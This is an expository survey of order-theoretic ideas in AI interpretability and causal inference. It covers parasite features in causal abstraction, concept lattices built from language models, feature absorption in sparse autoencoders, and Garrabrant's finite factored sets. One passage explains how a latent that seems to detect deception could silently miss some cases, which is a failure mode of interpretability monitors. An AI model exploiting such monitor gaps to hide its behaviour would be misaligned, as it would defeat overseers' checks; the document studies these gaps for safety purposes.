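*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) showed that even linear maps can find a variable the network does not use. Suppose one direction in a layer, g, is −1 when the subject of a sentence is "man" and 1 when it is "woman". Another direction, n, controls the verb, which is plural when n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. The network never uses g to choose the verb.

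A map can use the coordinates u = g and v = n − g, where g encodes gender and n encodes grammatical number. For "man", u is −1 and v is 0. Replacing u with 1, the value from a sentence about a woman, while keeping v at 0 gives n = v + u = 1, so the verb becomes plural. Replacing u with the value from another sentence about a man leaves the verb singular. Gender therefore appears to control the verb, but only because this choice of coordinates makes n change whenever u changes and v stays fixed.

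Sutter and colleagues produced this effect in a real language model, Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two dimensions. They then tested a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers using a "carry the one" variable. The sum 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so replacing the first sum's variable with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Their map could control the tens digit in this way, but deleting the two dimensions it used lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. The model may have compensated for the deletion, but the small drop suggests that it does not normally rely on those dimensions to add.

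Both maps worked on examples held out from training, so success on more examples of the same kind does not rule out a false match. A more informative check is to move the activations through the whole two-dimensional space and record how the output changes. In the two misleading cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. For the subject's grammatical number, a variable that the model does use, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their outputs.

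### Inclusion and equality

Verification passes the removal test because set inclusion defines soundness. Without an order on sets, we would lose that definition and the guarantees of every tool that relies on it. The Galois connection is less important because tools that use zonotopes work without it, although its abstraction map α supplies the training target for the mazes.

Abstract interpretation's main theorem about fixed points is also of little use here. The theorem guarantees that a sound analysis of a loop, repeated until nothing changes, covers everything the loop can do. Most of the networks in these benchmarks have no loops, so one pass through the layers is enough. The theorem does justify solving a Sudoku by repeated sound deductions, but it does not apply to the learned deductions, which are only approximately sound.

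Causal abstraction requires the two sides of an equation to agree, so an order is much less useful there. In a constructive abstraction, ω is automatically monotone, because fixing more groups of neurons fixes more of the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard leave monotonicity out of their main definition, and their argument does not need it. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) uses category theory to restate many versions of the theory as maps that preserve the answers to causal questions.

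The theorem that any algorithm can match any network is the one result that requires an order. Dependencies between the algorithm's variables partially order them, and the network's layers must be able to follow that order. An algorithm that requires ten successive steps therefore cannot match a three-layer network in this way, no matter how flexible the alignment map is.

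## Concept hierarchies in language models

To match a network to an algorithm, researchers must first decide which concepts to look for in the network. Many concepts can be ordered from specific to general. For example, every sparrow is a bird, and every bird is an animal. Several groups have looked for this order in neural networks, and one researcher has proposed that large language models represent concepts as a lattice.

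### Formal concept analysis

Formal concept analysis builds a lattice from a table of objects and their attributes.

| | Flies | Lays eggs | Swims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | yes | yes | yes |
| Sparrow | yes | yes | no |
| Penguin | no | yes | yes |

For a set of objects A, write A′ for the attributes that they all share. For a set of attributes B, write B′ for the objects that have all of them. For example, {sparrow, penguin}′ is {lays eggs}, and {flies}′ is {duck, sparrow}. Both maps reverse inclusion, because adding an object can only shrink the set of shared attributes. They form a Galois connection of the order-reversing kind:

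A ⊆ B′ exactly when B ⊆ A′.

Each side means that every object in A has every attribute in B.

Going across and back is a closure operator. From {flies} we get {duck, sparrow}, and from there {flies, lays eggs}. The closure adds "lays eggs" because every animal in the table that flies also lays eggs. If we added a bat, this would no longer hold, so the closure depends on which animals are in the table.

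A *formal concept* is a pair (A, B) in which A′ = B and B′ = A. This table has four:

| Objects | Attributes |
|---|---|
| duck, sparrow, penguin | lays eggs |
| duck, sparrow | flies, lays eggs |
| duck, penguin | lays eggs, swims |
| duck | flies, lays eggs, swims |

A concept with more objects ranks higher. The two middle concepts are incomparable. Their meet contains only the duck, the one object that belongs to both. Their join has only the attribute they share, "lays eggs", so it contains all three animals. Moving down the lattice removes objects and adds attributes. Every finite table of yes-or-no entries gives a complete lattice in this way, whatever the entries mean.

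### Filling in the table from a language model

In *From Tokens to Lattices*, Xiong and Staab (2025) built such tables from BERT, an older language model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it.

1. They wrote a sentence with two gaps, such as "The … is an animal that can …".
2. They filled one gap, for instance with "fly", and recorded the probability that BERT gave to each animal's name in the other.
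3. They repeated this with two rewordings and took the average or the maximum.
4. They rescaled the logarithms of the probabilities to run from 0 to 1, and entered "yes" wherever the result exceeded a threshold.

The method worked well for regions and their official languages. The standard BERT model ranked a correct match first 75 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a baseline that measured distances between the model's internal vectors. For animals and 25 behaviours, BERT's figure was only 8 per cent. BERT also did poorly on diseases and symptoms, but a version trained on biomedical text did much better. Xiong and Staab suggest that the model learns a pairing better when it appears more often in the training text.

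The lattice for regions included a concept that has no common name and covers regions where people speak both German and French, such as Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium. Xiong and Staab call such concepts "latent". But any accurate table of official languages would produce this concept, so it is not evidence that BERT represents these regions as a group.

A mostly correct table can also give a lattice very different from the correct one. If a model wrongly recorded that penguins fly, eight of the nine entries in the bird table would still be right, but the table would give only two concepts, neither of them among the original four. Xiong and Staab tested whether their tables assign objects to the right concepts, by checking whether an object has every attribute on a concept's list. This is a stricter test of the entries, but it does not compare the whole lattice with the correct one.

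### The Lattice Representation Hypothesis

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, applied the idea to models that generate text, including Llama and Gemma. It builds on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a model represents an attribute as a direction in the space of its activations. Xiong adds a threshold to each direction. If v is the vector for an object, d the direction for an attribute and τ its threshold, the object has the attribute when

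v · d ≥ τ.

Each attribute then divides the space in two, and a concept is the region where all its attributes hold.

The paper's main theorem is that the concepts defined in this way form a complete lattice. The proof uses the directions and thresholds only to fill in a table, then applies the standard result that every such table yields a lattice. The theorem would also hold for random vectors, so it provides no information about language models, and the case for the hypothesis depends on the experiments.

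Xiong used five domains from WordNet, a database that links each concept to more general ones. The domains ranged in size from 1,009 events to 7,704 plants. WordNet does not list attributes, so GPT-4o proposed between 60 and 184 for each domain and labelled each object "yes" or "no" for each attribute. To get a vector for each object, Xiong averaged a model's final-layer activations over the object's synonyms. For each attribute, a standard statistical method then found the direction that best separated the "yes" objects from the "no" objects. The threshold was halfway between the two groups.

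To predict whether concept A is a kind of concept B, Xiong gave each concept a profile π, which lists how far its vectors extend along each attribute's direction. The score is

Σ φ(π_B(m)) · σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m)),

where the sums run over the attributes m, φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ) and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It is high when A is strong on the attributes that are prominent in B. WordNet's links served as the correct answers.

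The table gives F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B. These penalise both false alarms and misses, and reach 100 for perfect predictions. The "mean" baseline uses only the centres of groups of vectors.

| Domain | Attributes: Xiong's method | Attributes: mean | Attributes: random | Order: Xiong's method | Order: mean | Order: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 63.7 | 45.3 | 77.1 | 66.7 | 47.3 |
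| Plants | 82.4 | 63.3 | 47.3 | 70.4 | 63.8 | 47.6 |
| Food | 80.1 | 68.1 | 46.4 | 75.4 | 55.7 | 33.3 |
| Events | 71.5 | 63.9 | 48.6 | 68.3 | 59.1 | 50.2 |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 68.4 | 50.1 | 69.6 | 56.8 | 49.8 |

Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B gave similar results. Across the three models and five domains, Xiong's method beat the mean baseline in all 15 comparisons for attributes and in 14 of 15 for order. The exception was Mistral on plants, where Xiong's method scored 57.1 and the baseline scored 60.5.

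The attribute scores are good evidence that simple directions in these models track many ordinary attributes. The order scores are harder to interpret, because GPT-4o's labels may already contain much of the order. If GPT-4o labels birds as feathered and egg-laying, and eagles as feathered, egg-laying and able to hunt, its labels already place eagles below birds. Directions fitted to those labels would then help reproduce that order. Predicting WordNet's links from GPT-4o's labels alone would show how much the labels contribute, but Xiong does not report this comparison.

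Scoring pairs one at a time also does not show that the predictions form an order. Suppose there are two attributes and we accept "A is a kind of B" when the score is at least 0.5. Take concepts with profiles (0.71, −0.71), (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.71, 0.71). Under the formula, the first is a kind of the second and the second is a kind of the third, but the first is not a kind of the third, so the accepted relation is not transitive.

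### The meet formula

Xiong's method of computing meets has a more basic problem. The paper defines the meet of two concepts as the region that satisfies all the attributes of both, so the meet's attributes are the union of theirs. But the paper combines profiles by taking the minimum of the two values for each attribute.

The bird table shows that these disagree. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", flying birds have the profile (1, 1, 0) and swimming birds have (0, 1, 1). Their union is (1, 1, 1), the profile of the duck, which is the correct meet. The minimum is (0, 1, 0), or "lays eggs", which is the join. Xiong's formula for joins takes the maximum, which gives the duck, so the two formulas are swapped. The profiles list attributes. If they listed objects, the minimum would be right for meets, because a meet contains only the objects that belong to both concepts.

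The published examples do not look like meets either. For "eagle" and "falcon", the top results include "hawk" and "osprey", although no hawk is both an eagle and a falcon. For "horse" and "zebra", the results begin with "horse", "pony" and "stallion". The join examples are more convincing. For "dog" and "wolf", the results include "predator", "animal" and "canine".

Xiong also reports that the formulas rank WordNet's own meets and joins higher than the baselines do. However, WordNet provides few demanding tests of a meet because it is nearly a tree. In a tree, two concepts share a more specific concept only if one is a kind of the other, and their meet is then the more specific of the two. The animal domain has 7,342 concepts and 7,473 links, which is 132 more links than a tree of that size would have.

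### Training an image classifier with a lattice

A lattice can also guide training. Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) tried this with image classifiers in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*. They started from *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict attributes that people understand, such as "white body", and then use them to predict the class. These models usually predict all the attributes at one late layer. Vemuri and colleagues instead had the network predict general attributes at earlier layers and specific ones at later layers.

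1. They built a concept lattice from a table of classes and attributes. Experts had labelled the attributes for AwA2, a dataset of 50 animals, and a language model generated them for ImageNet100 and CIFAR100.
2. They grouped the network's activations at each stage into clusters and counted how many classes each cluster mixed together. They then paired each stage with a level of the lattice whose concepts contain a similar number of classes.
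3. At each chosen stage, they trained the network to predict the attributes at that level and a group of classes that could still be correct. For a cat, an early group might be dog, cat and tiger.
4. They multiplied each stage's class scores by a factor based on the previous stage's scores, so a class that an early stage had ruled out rarely returned.

The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly.

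| Model | ImageNet100 | AwA2 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten existing methods | 88.3 | 93.1 | 79.1 |
| Lattice, with all attributes after the main network | 88.4 | 88.3 | 82.4 |
| Lattice, spread through the network | 91.9 | 92.1 | 79.5 |
| Hierarchy written by GPT-4, spread through the network | 91.5 | 92.7 | 80.4 |

Spreading the attributes also made the network's intermediate layers separate the classes more cleanly than any of the existing methods. But using a hierarchy that GPT-4 wrote from the same table gave about the same accuracy, and slightly higher accuracy on two of the three datasets. The gains in accuracy therefore seem to come from nested groups of classes, not from formal concept analysis in particular. The models in this comparison used only two levels, although the AwA2 lattice has 64,315 concepts on 26 levels.

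Vemuri and colleagues argue that the lattice model has the advantage of using its attributes, while the model with GPT-4's hierarchy passes information about the class around them. When they switched off 1 per cent of the attributes at random, accuracy on ImageNet100 fell from 91.9 to 60.6 per cent with the lattice, but only from 91.5 to 89.2 per cent with GPT-4's hierarchy. On AwA2, neither model lost even one percentage point. If the lattice model does rely more on its attributes, that would make its explanations more trustworthy, but the drop on ImageNet100 could also mean that the model is fragile.

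### When a general feature fails to fire

Unlike formal concept analysis, a *sparse autoencoder* does not need a list of attributes. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a *latent*, fires on only some inputs, and researchers work out its meaning from those inputs.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) found that the order of concepts often does not show in when latents fire. If latents matched concepts, the inputs that activate a latent for the word "short" would be a subset of those that activate a latent for "starts with S". In one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, however, a latent fires on most words that start with S but not on "short". A latent specific to "short" fires instead and supplies the information about the first letter. It points only about a fifth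 as much in the "starts with S" direction as the first latent does, but fires about five times as strongly. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

They call this *feature absorption*, and it happens because training penalises a sparse autoencoder for using many latents or activating them strongly. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. Representing both with separate latents takes a total strength of 2, while a single latent that points along their sum represents both with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder still needs the general latent for other words, so it minimises the penalty by having that latent fire on every S-word except "short". The two latents then never fire together,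 and someone who inferred the order of concepts from their firing would find them incomparable.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause by training an autoencoder on artificial data with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the latent for the specific feature absorbed the general feature.

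This matters for safety because a latent that seems to detect deception could miss one kind of deception entirely. Looking at the inputs where it fires would not reveal the gap.

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a word's first letter from the model's activations. Their absorption rate is the share of correctly classified words for which the general latents do not activate and one specific latent clearly provides the first-letter information. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in autoencoders with larger dictionaries and in those that used fewer latents at a time. The rate probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where the general latent activates weakly or several specific latents provide the information together. *SAEBench* (2025),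 a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, extended the measure to include these cases.

The same pressure can also erase the specific concepts. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this opposite failure, in which "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into a single latent for "fruit". Suppose k fruits are active together, and each consists of a shared fruit direction plus α times a direction of its own. If each active latent costs λ, separate latents cost λk in total. A single fruit latent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

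λ > α²k/(k − 1).

If α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 when two fruits are active and falls towards 0.25 as more are active. When only one fruit is active, using its own latent always gives a lower loss.

### Nested training

The leading remedy for the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found is to train nested dictionaries, a method Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The autoencoder must reconstruct the activations from its first few latents alone, then from a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. The smallest set has too few latents to give every word its own, so its "starts with S" latent needs to fire on "short" as well.

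*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, on SAEBench, nested training substantially reduced absorption in Gemma 2 2B compared with other designs. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 3 models, also uses nested training, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026). But the nesting orders only the dictionaries, and *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that it does not show which specific latent belongs under which general one.

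Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tried to recover those links in autoencoders for image models. They drew a link from one latent to another if the first was usually active when the second was. Some of the resulting hierarchies made sense, such as one that placed chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. Others grouped concepts by a shared word instead of by meaning, such as one that placed both swimming pools and billiards under a "pool" latent.

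Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. With nested dictionaries, about 2 of the 1,012 latents in the hierarchy were at the third level or deeper. A variant that nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionaries had 1,147 of 3,341 at those levels. Another design built the hierarchy into the autoencoder, but its "specific" latents were often more abstract than the general ones above them.

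Nested training also left a milder form of absorption. The general latent now usually fired when the specific one did, but it tended to fire more weakly as the specific one fired more strongly. A monitor that checked only whether the general latent fired would work better than before, but one that relied on how strongly the latent fired could still give wrong results. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with a consistent hierarchy might be more useful than a sparser one without it.

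### Finding and changing behaviour

None of these experiments used a concept lattice to discover or change how a language model behaves. Xiong proposes steering a model towards the meet of two attributes, but does not test it. One could attempt this without a lattice by adding both attributes' directions to the model's activations. Zhang and colleagues added a direction for a family of concepts to a small language model's activations, which made words for the general category more likely. Reversing the direction made them less likely. But a direction for a specific member of the family had the same median effect, so the result does not depend on ranking the family above its member.

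The closest case is the image classifier. When it made a mistake, Vemuri and colleagues found the stage at which the correct class had dropped out of the predicted group and changed attributes there. On ImageNet100, this fixed more mistakes than changing attributes at the final stage. The procedure needs nested groups of classes. GPT-4's hierarchy also provides these, but they did not report whether the procedure would work as well with it. Without formal concept analysis, we would lose a way to build the groups in 2 to 37 seconds per dataset and the guarantee that they nest correctly.

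The simpler order between general and specific features matters more. Chanin and colleagues needed it to explain why a latent misses certain words, though they could have counted those words without it. Absorption occurs because one feature implies another, and in their artificial data it disappeared when the features were independent.

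## Inferring time order from partitions

Formal concept analysis requires a list of attributes supplied in advance, and Judea Pearl's method of causal inference similarly requires a list of variables. The method is used to find a *causal graph*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The *d-separation* rule shows which variables a graph makes independent of each other, either outright or once we know the values of others. If a graph implies exactly the independences in the data, its arrows suggest which variables came first.

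Garrabrant objects that the results of causal inference depend heavily on the choice of variables. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom may then reason about the wrong variables. We could avoid choosing by considering every variable, one for each partition of the possible cases, but then many variables would be functions of one another, and causal graphs work poorly for such variables.

*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) explains why causal graphs can fail to represent independences when one variable determines another. Suppose X lists the energy of every particle in a gas, Y is the average energy, and Z is a noisy thermometer reading of Y. Once we know Y, we learn nothing more about Z from X, and once we know X, we learn nothing more about Z from Y, because X determines Y. Under d-separation, these two facts would imply that Z is independent of X and Y together,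 but a working thermometer's reading depends on the average energy. No causal graph therefore implies exactly the right independences for these variables.

Garrabrant's *finite factored sets* replace the graph with a way of writing the set of cases as a product. The motive came from AI alignment. According to *Finite Factored Sets*, a talk transcript published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the aim was to become less confused about intelligence, optimisation and agency.

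### Factorisations and histories

A *factorisation* of a set is a collection of partitions, called *factors*, each with at least two parts. Whichever part we choose from each factor, the chosen parts must have exactly one element in common. The four-state device has four factorisations:

- low/high and even/odd;
- low/high and outer/inner;
- even/odd and outer/inner;
- the finest partition, {0|1|2|3}, on its own (the *trivial* factorisation).

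In the second, for example, state 0 is the only state that is both low and outer, and state 2 is the only state that is both high and inner. The three partitions low/high, even/odd and outer/inner do not together form a factorisation, because no state is low, even and inner.

A set of factors *determines* a variable if their values fix its value. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it, in the sense that every other determining set contains it. If the factors are low/high and outer/inner, the history of low/high contains only low/high, while the history of even/odd contains both factors.

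To prove that a smallest set exists, suppose that C and D both determine a variable X, and take any two elements s and t that agree on the factors C and D share.

1. Let r be the element that matches s on the factors in C and matches t on all the others. It exists because a factorisation allows every combination of parts.
2. r agrees with s on C, so r and s have the same value of X.
3. r also agrees with t on D. Outside C it matches t by construction, and on the shared factors s and t are the same.
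4. So r and t have the same value of X, and therefore s and t do too.

The shared factors therefore determine X by themselves. There are finitely many determining sets, so we can intersect them all to get the history.

Step 1 would fail if we used all three two-part partitions of the device as factors. Outer/inner would determine itself, and low/high and even/odd would together determine it too, but these two sets share no factors. The theory compares variables by comparing their histories, so without a unique smallest determining set, the answer could depend on which one we picked.

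Histories also give a Galois connection. Rank finer partitions higher, and rank sets of factors by inclusion. Then

history(X) ⊆ C exactly when X is at most as fine as the common refinement of C.

Going across and back is a closure operator that sends a partition to the common refinement of its history. With the factors low/high and outer/inner, it leaves low/high unchanged but sends even/odd to {0|1|2|3}. Garrabrant calls a partition *counterfactable* if the operator leaves it unchanged. Suppose the device is in state 0 and we ask what would have happened if the number had been odd. Switching outer to inner gives state 1, and switching low to high gives state 3, so the question has no single answer. If we ask instead what would have happened if the number had been high, the only answer is state 3.

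### Orthogonality and time

Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common. X is *before* Y if X's history is a subset of Y's, and *strictly before* Y if it is a proper subset. If X is before Y and the factors take their values one at a time, in any order, X's value is settled no later than Y's.

This relation is a preorder rather than a partial order, because different variables can have the same history. It also reflects dependence rather than clock time. If someone writes down the result of a coin toss a day later, the note has the same history as the toss.

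Orthogonality is enough to recover the time order. Garrabrant proved that X is before Y exactly when everything orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. If X's history contained a factor that Y's did not, that factor would be orthogonal to Y but not to X.

Conditioning on an event E requires more care. The history of X given E is the smallest set C of factors that meets two conditions:

- within E, the factors in C determine X;
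- if we take the factors in C from one case in E and the rest from another, the result is still in E.

Suppose the factors are low/high and even/odd, and we learn that the state is outer, so it is 0 or 3. The low/high factor still determines the low/high variable, but combining "low" from state 0 with "odd" from state 3 gives state 1, which is not outer. The histories of low/high and even/odd given "outer" therefore each contain both factors. This is the right result, because once we know the state is outer, we can work out either variable from the other.

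X and Y are orthogonal given Z if their histories are disjoint given each value of Z. This resolves the problem with the gas, because the average is a constant given every particle's energy. A constant has an empty history, so the average is orthogonal to the thermometer reading given those energies.

### The fundamental theorem

A probability distribution on a factored set is one that makes the factors independent. The fundamental theorem states that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if, for every such distribution P and all values x, y and z,

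P(x and z) · P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) · P(z).

This equation is the usual definition of conditional independence. The proof turns events into polynomials. The letters l, h, e and o stand for "low", "high", "even" and "odd". The event "low" becomes le + lo, with one term for each state in the event, and "outer" becomes le + ho. Replacing each letter with the probability of its part gives the probability of the event.

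The first polynomial factors as l(e + o), so learning that the state is low leaves the two factors independent. The second can't be factored this way, so learning that the state is outer links the two factors.

1. Suppose X and Y have disjoint histories given z. The polynomial for z then splits into one part for X's history and another for the remaining factors. The polynomials for the other three events split in the same way, and both sides of the equation turn out to be the same product.
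2. Conversely, suppose the equation holds for every distribution. The difference between the two sides is then a polynomial that is zero throughout a whole region, so it is zero everywhere, and the two sides are identical as polynomials.
3. Take any irreducible divisor p of the polynomial for z. It divides the left side for every x and y. So it must divide the polynomial for "x and z" whatever x is, or the one for "y and z" whatever y is. Otherwise we could choose an x and a y for which it divided neither, and it could not divide their product.
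4. Each such p corresponds to a group of factors. If p divides the polynomial for "x and z" for every x, then X's history given z contains none of that group. The same holds for Y, so no factor can be in both histories.

### Which bit came first?

In binary, the device's states are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Low/high is the first bit, even/odd is the second, and outer/inner records whether the two bits match (their *exclusive-or*). Suppose we observe these frequencies:

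| State | Bits match? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | yes | 0.56 |
| 01 | no | 0.14 |
| 10 | no | 0.06 |
| 11 | yes | 0.24 |

The two bits are statistically dependent. A causal graph with an arrow from the first bit to the second can produce these frequencies, but so can one with the arrow reversed, so we can't tell from a graph of the two bits which came first.

However, the bits match 80 per cent of the time whether the first bit is 0 or 1. They match 90 per cent of the time when the second bit is 0, and 63 per cent when it is 1. Whether the bits match is therefore independent of the first bit but not of the second. Garrabrant proved that if this independence reflects orthogonality, the first bit is strictly before the second. H₁, H₂ and M denote the histories of the first bit, the second bit and whether they match.

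1. The second bit and the match together determine the first bit, so H₁ is contained in the union of H₂ and M.
2. H₁ and M are disjoint, so H₁ is contained in H₂.
3. By the same argument with the first bit and the match exchanged, M is also contained in H₂.
4. The match is not constant, so M is not empty. H₂ therefore contains something that H₁ does not.

The proof covers every factored set that fits the data, including those with hidden factors. Pearl's method would reach a similar answer if someone added the match to the graph as a third variable, because both arrows would then point to the second bit. The factored set has the advantage that nobody has to think of adding that variable.

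The result is also about which concepts are basic. Here the first bit and the match are basic, and the second bit is derived from them. Garrabrant compares this to a symbol that is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, where the number and the colour vary independently. Contrived concepts that mix the two, such as "blue and 0, or green and 1", would have longer histories than colour or number alone.

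### Coincidental independence

The argument fails if the independence is a coincidence. A causal graph with an arrow from the first bit to the second allows the chance of a match to differ between the two values of the first bit, but both chances might happen to be 80 per cent. Pearl's method also has to assume that independences are not coincidences.

Sometimes the data can only be explained by a coincidence. If all four states are equally likely, the first bit, the second bit and whether they match are pairwise independent. The argument above would then put each of them strictly before the others, which is impossible. Garrabrant expects this distribution to be common among probabilities for logical statements and does not know how to infer an order from it.

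Garrabrant and colleagues proved a result that could help to identify coincidental independences. If an independence holds for every distribution in some region, however small, it holds for all distributions on the factored set. A coincidental independence must therefore disappear under some arbitrarily small change in the factors' probabilities. For example, if two bits are set by separate fair coins, the first bit is independent of whether the two match, but it stops being so if the second coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time. The two bits remain independent of each other. Someone who could observe the system under slightly different conditions could look for independences that disappear in this way.

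### Searching for a factored set

The numbers of parts in the factors multiply to give the size of the set, so a set with a prime number of elements has only the trivial factorisation. All variables that are not constant then have the same history, and none is strictly before another. For other sizes the number of factorisations grows quickly, though unevenly:

| Elements | Factorisations |
|---|---|
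| 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 61 |
| 8 | 1,681 |
| 12 | 13,638,241 |
| 23 | 1 |
| 24 | about 4.5 × 10²¹ |

A prime number of observed cases does not rule out a time order, because the factored set may be larger than the set of observable cases. In another example, Garrabrant adds a third bit that depends on the first two only through the second. The independences imply that the first bit is strictly before the second and the second strictly before the third. One model that fits has a hidden factor with three values, which set the third bit to 0, set it to 1, or make it copy the second. This model has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 elements for eight observable cases.

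Hidden elements make the search harder because there is no known limit on how many a model might need. Garrabrant left open whether any procedure can always decide if a given time order follows from a given set of independences. The amount of data is also an obstacle, since a set of eight cases has 4,140 partitions, which gives about 71 billion statements of the form "X is independent of Y given Z" to consider.

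Inference might be possible even without any independences. A model with three factors of two parts each has only three free probabilities, while a distribution over five observed cases has four. The model could therefore produce only some of the possible distributions, so data that fit one of them would be evidence for it. Garrabrant suggested this approach but did not develop it.

### Causal graphs and infinite sets

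*Factored Space Models* starts from a product of sets and treats variables as functions on it rather than as partitions. Garrabrant and colleagues showed how to turn any causal graph into such a product. Each variable gets one factor for every combination of values its direct causes can take, and the causes' actual values determine which factor gives the variable its value. For an arrow from the first bit to the second, the factors are the first bit, the second bit's value if the first is 0, and its value if the first is 1.

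In the resulting model, d-separation between the graph's variables is equivalent to conditional orthogonality, and one variable is strictly before another exactly when it is an ancestor of the other in the graph. The fundamental theorem therefore includes the corresponding theorem about d-separation as a special case, and extends it to variables that are functions of others. The model can get large, because a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 factors.

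Infinite sets need a different definition of history. Suppose there are infinitely many coins, and let X record whether only finitely many land heads. Changing one coin never changes X, so the set of all coins except one determines X, whichever coin we leave out. The intersection of these sets is empty, and the empty set does not determine X, so there is no smallest determining set.

In *A Theory of Structural Independence*, Mayer (2024) solved this by fixing which events have probability zero and then ignoring them. If the coins are independent, the probability that only finitely many land heads is either 0 or 1. X therefore counts as a constant, so an empty history is correct. Mayer proved the fundamental theorem in this setting and showed that no single definition of history works for all distributions if they differ in which events have probability zero.

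The argument about the two bits extends to numbers. Suppose a room gets an amount of heat V₁ from the sun and V₂ from a heater. If V₁ is independent of the total V₁ + V₂, and this is not a coincidence, Mayer's theorem implies that V₁ is a direct or indirect cause of V₂. A thermostat would create this independence if it reduced the heater's output by exactly V₁.

Mayer calls this a toy example, and the April 2025 version of the paper still lists causal discovery as further work. Garrabrant and colleagues expressed interest in, but did not develop, the idea of using factored spaces to interpret neural networks, where a concept may be a function of many neurons. So far the work has produced theorems and small examples, but no practical algorithm or experiment on a trained model.

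### Observation and decision

Garrabrant also used orthogonality to define when an agent observes an event. Let A be the agent's choice, E an event and W everything the agent cares about. The agent observes E if A is orthogonal to whether E happens, and A is orthogonal to W given that E does not happen. The agent can then safely choose as if E were true, because its choice makes no difference to W if E does not happen.

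Two puzzles from decision theory violate these conditions. In the first, a predictor fills a transparent box according to how it expects the agent to respond to the contents. The agent sees the contents, but its choice is not orthogonal to them, so the first condition fails. In the second, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, the predictor pays the agent only if the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that sees tails does not observe tails in this sense, because its choice affects what happens on heads.

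A similar idea might remove an apparent loop in decisions. An agent chooses by predicting the effects of its choice, so the effects seem to come both before and after it. Garrabrant suggests treating the prediction as a coarser version of the effects. The prediction can then come before the choice, and the choice before the full effects. Garrabrant describes these applications as speculative. So far they consist of definitions and proposals, with no theorem about how agents behave.

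### What depends on smallest sets

The proof about the two bits passes the removal test because it compares smallest determining sets by inclusion, and these exist only because determining sets are closed under intersection. We could define orthogonality without histories, as the condition that the factors divide into two groups, one that determines X and another that determines Y, and then define "before" from orthogonality. But to show that the first bit comes before the second, we would still need to know that each variable has a smallest determining set.

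The partition lattice is easier to do without, since *Factored Space Models* keeps the main theorems while using ordinary variables. The proof of the harder half of the fundamental theorem relies on the algebra of polynomials, although stating the theorem requires conditional histories. None of these results uses the common coarsening of two partitions or a fixed-point theorem.

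## Finding concepts that two agents share

Garrabrant compares variables by the factors behind them. We can also compare variables directly, as we did with questions about the four-state device, by ranking X at or below Y when Y determines X. This order helps us work out when one agent can express its concepts in terms of those of another agent with a different model of the world.

### The information two variables share

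Claude Shannon described this order in 1953. It is the lattice of partitions again, with finer partitions higher, except that we ignore cases with probability zero.

The join of X and Y is the pair (X, Y). Their meet is the common coarsening, the most detailed variable that X and Y each determine on their own. The meet is central to finding shared concepts, though Garrabrant's theorems did not use it.

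*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Further coins then pick each word in a list, either "cat" or "dog" for animals and either "hammer" or "saw" for tools. We find the meet of the first two words by linking each value of word 1 to every value of word 2 that can occur with it. Each word links to both words from its own topic and to none from the other, so the links form two groups. The meet records which group the words are in, which is the topic.

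In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner studied the size of the meet, now known as *common information*. They measured it by its entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin has one bit. The two words have one bit of common information and one bit of *mutual information*, the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

Common information and mutual information usually differ. Suppose X is a fair bit and Y is a copy of X that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. All four combinations of values can occur, so linking the values that can occur together produces a single group, and the meet is a constant. The common information is therefore zero, although the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the copy is wrong only one time in a thousand, the mutual information rises to 0.99 bits, but the common information is still zero. The common information becomes one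 bit only when errors are impossible. One extra entry in the table of possible combinations can therefore change the result greatly, as it can with concept lattices.

Longer sequences do not help. Gács and Körner proved that if one person sees many such Xs and another sees the matching Ys, they cannot extract shared random bits at any positive rate while making the chance of disagreement as small as they like.

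### Mediators and redundant variables

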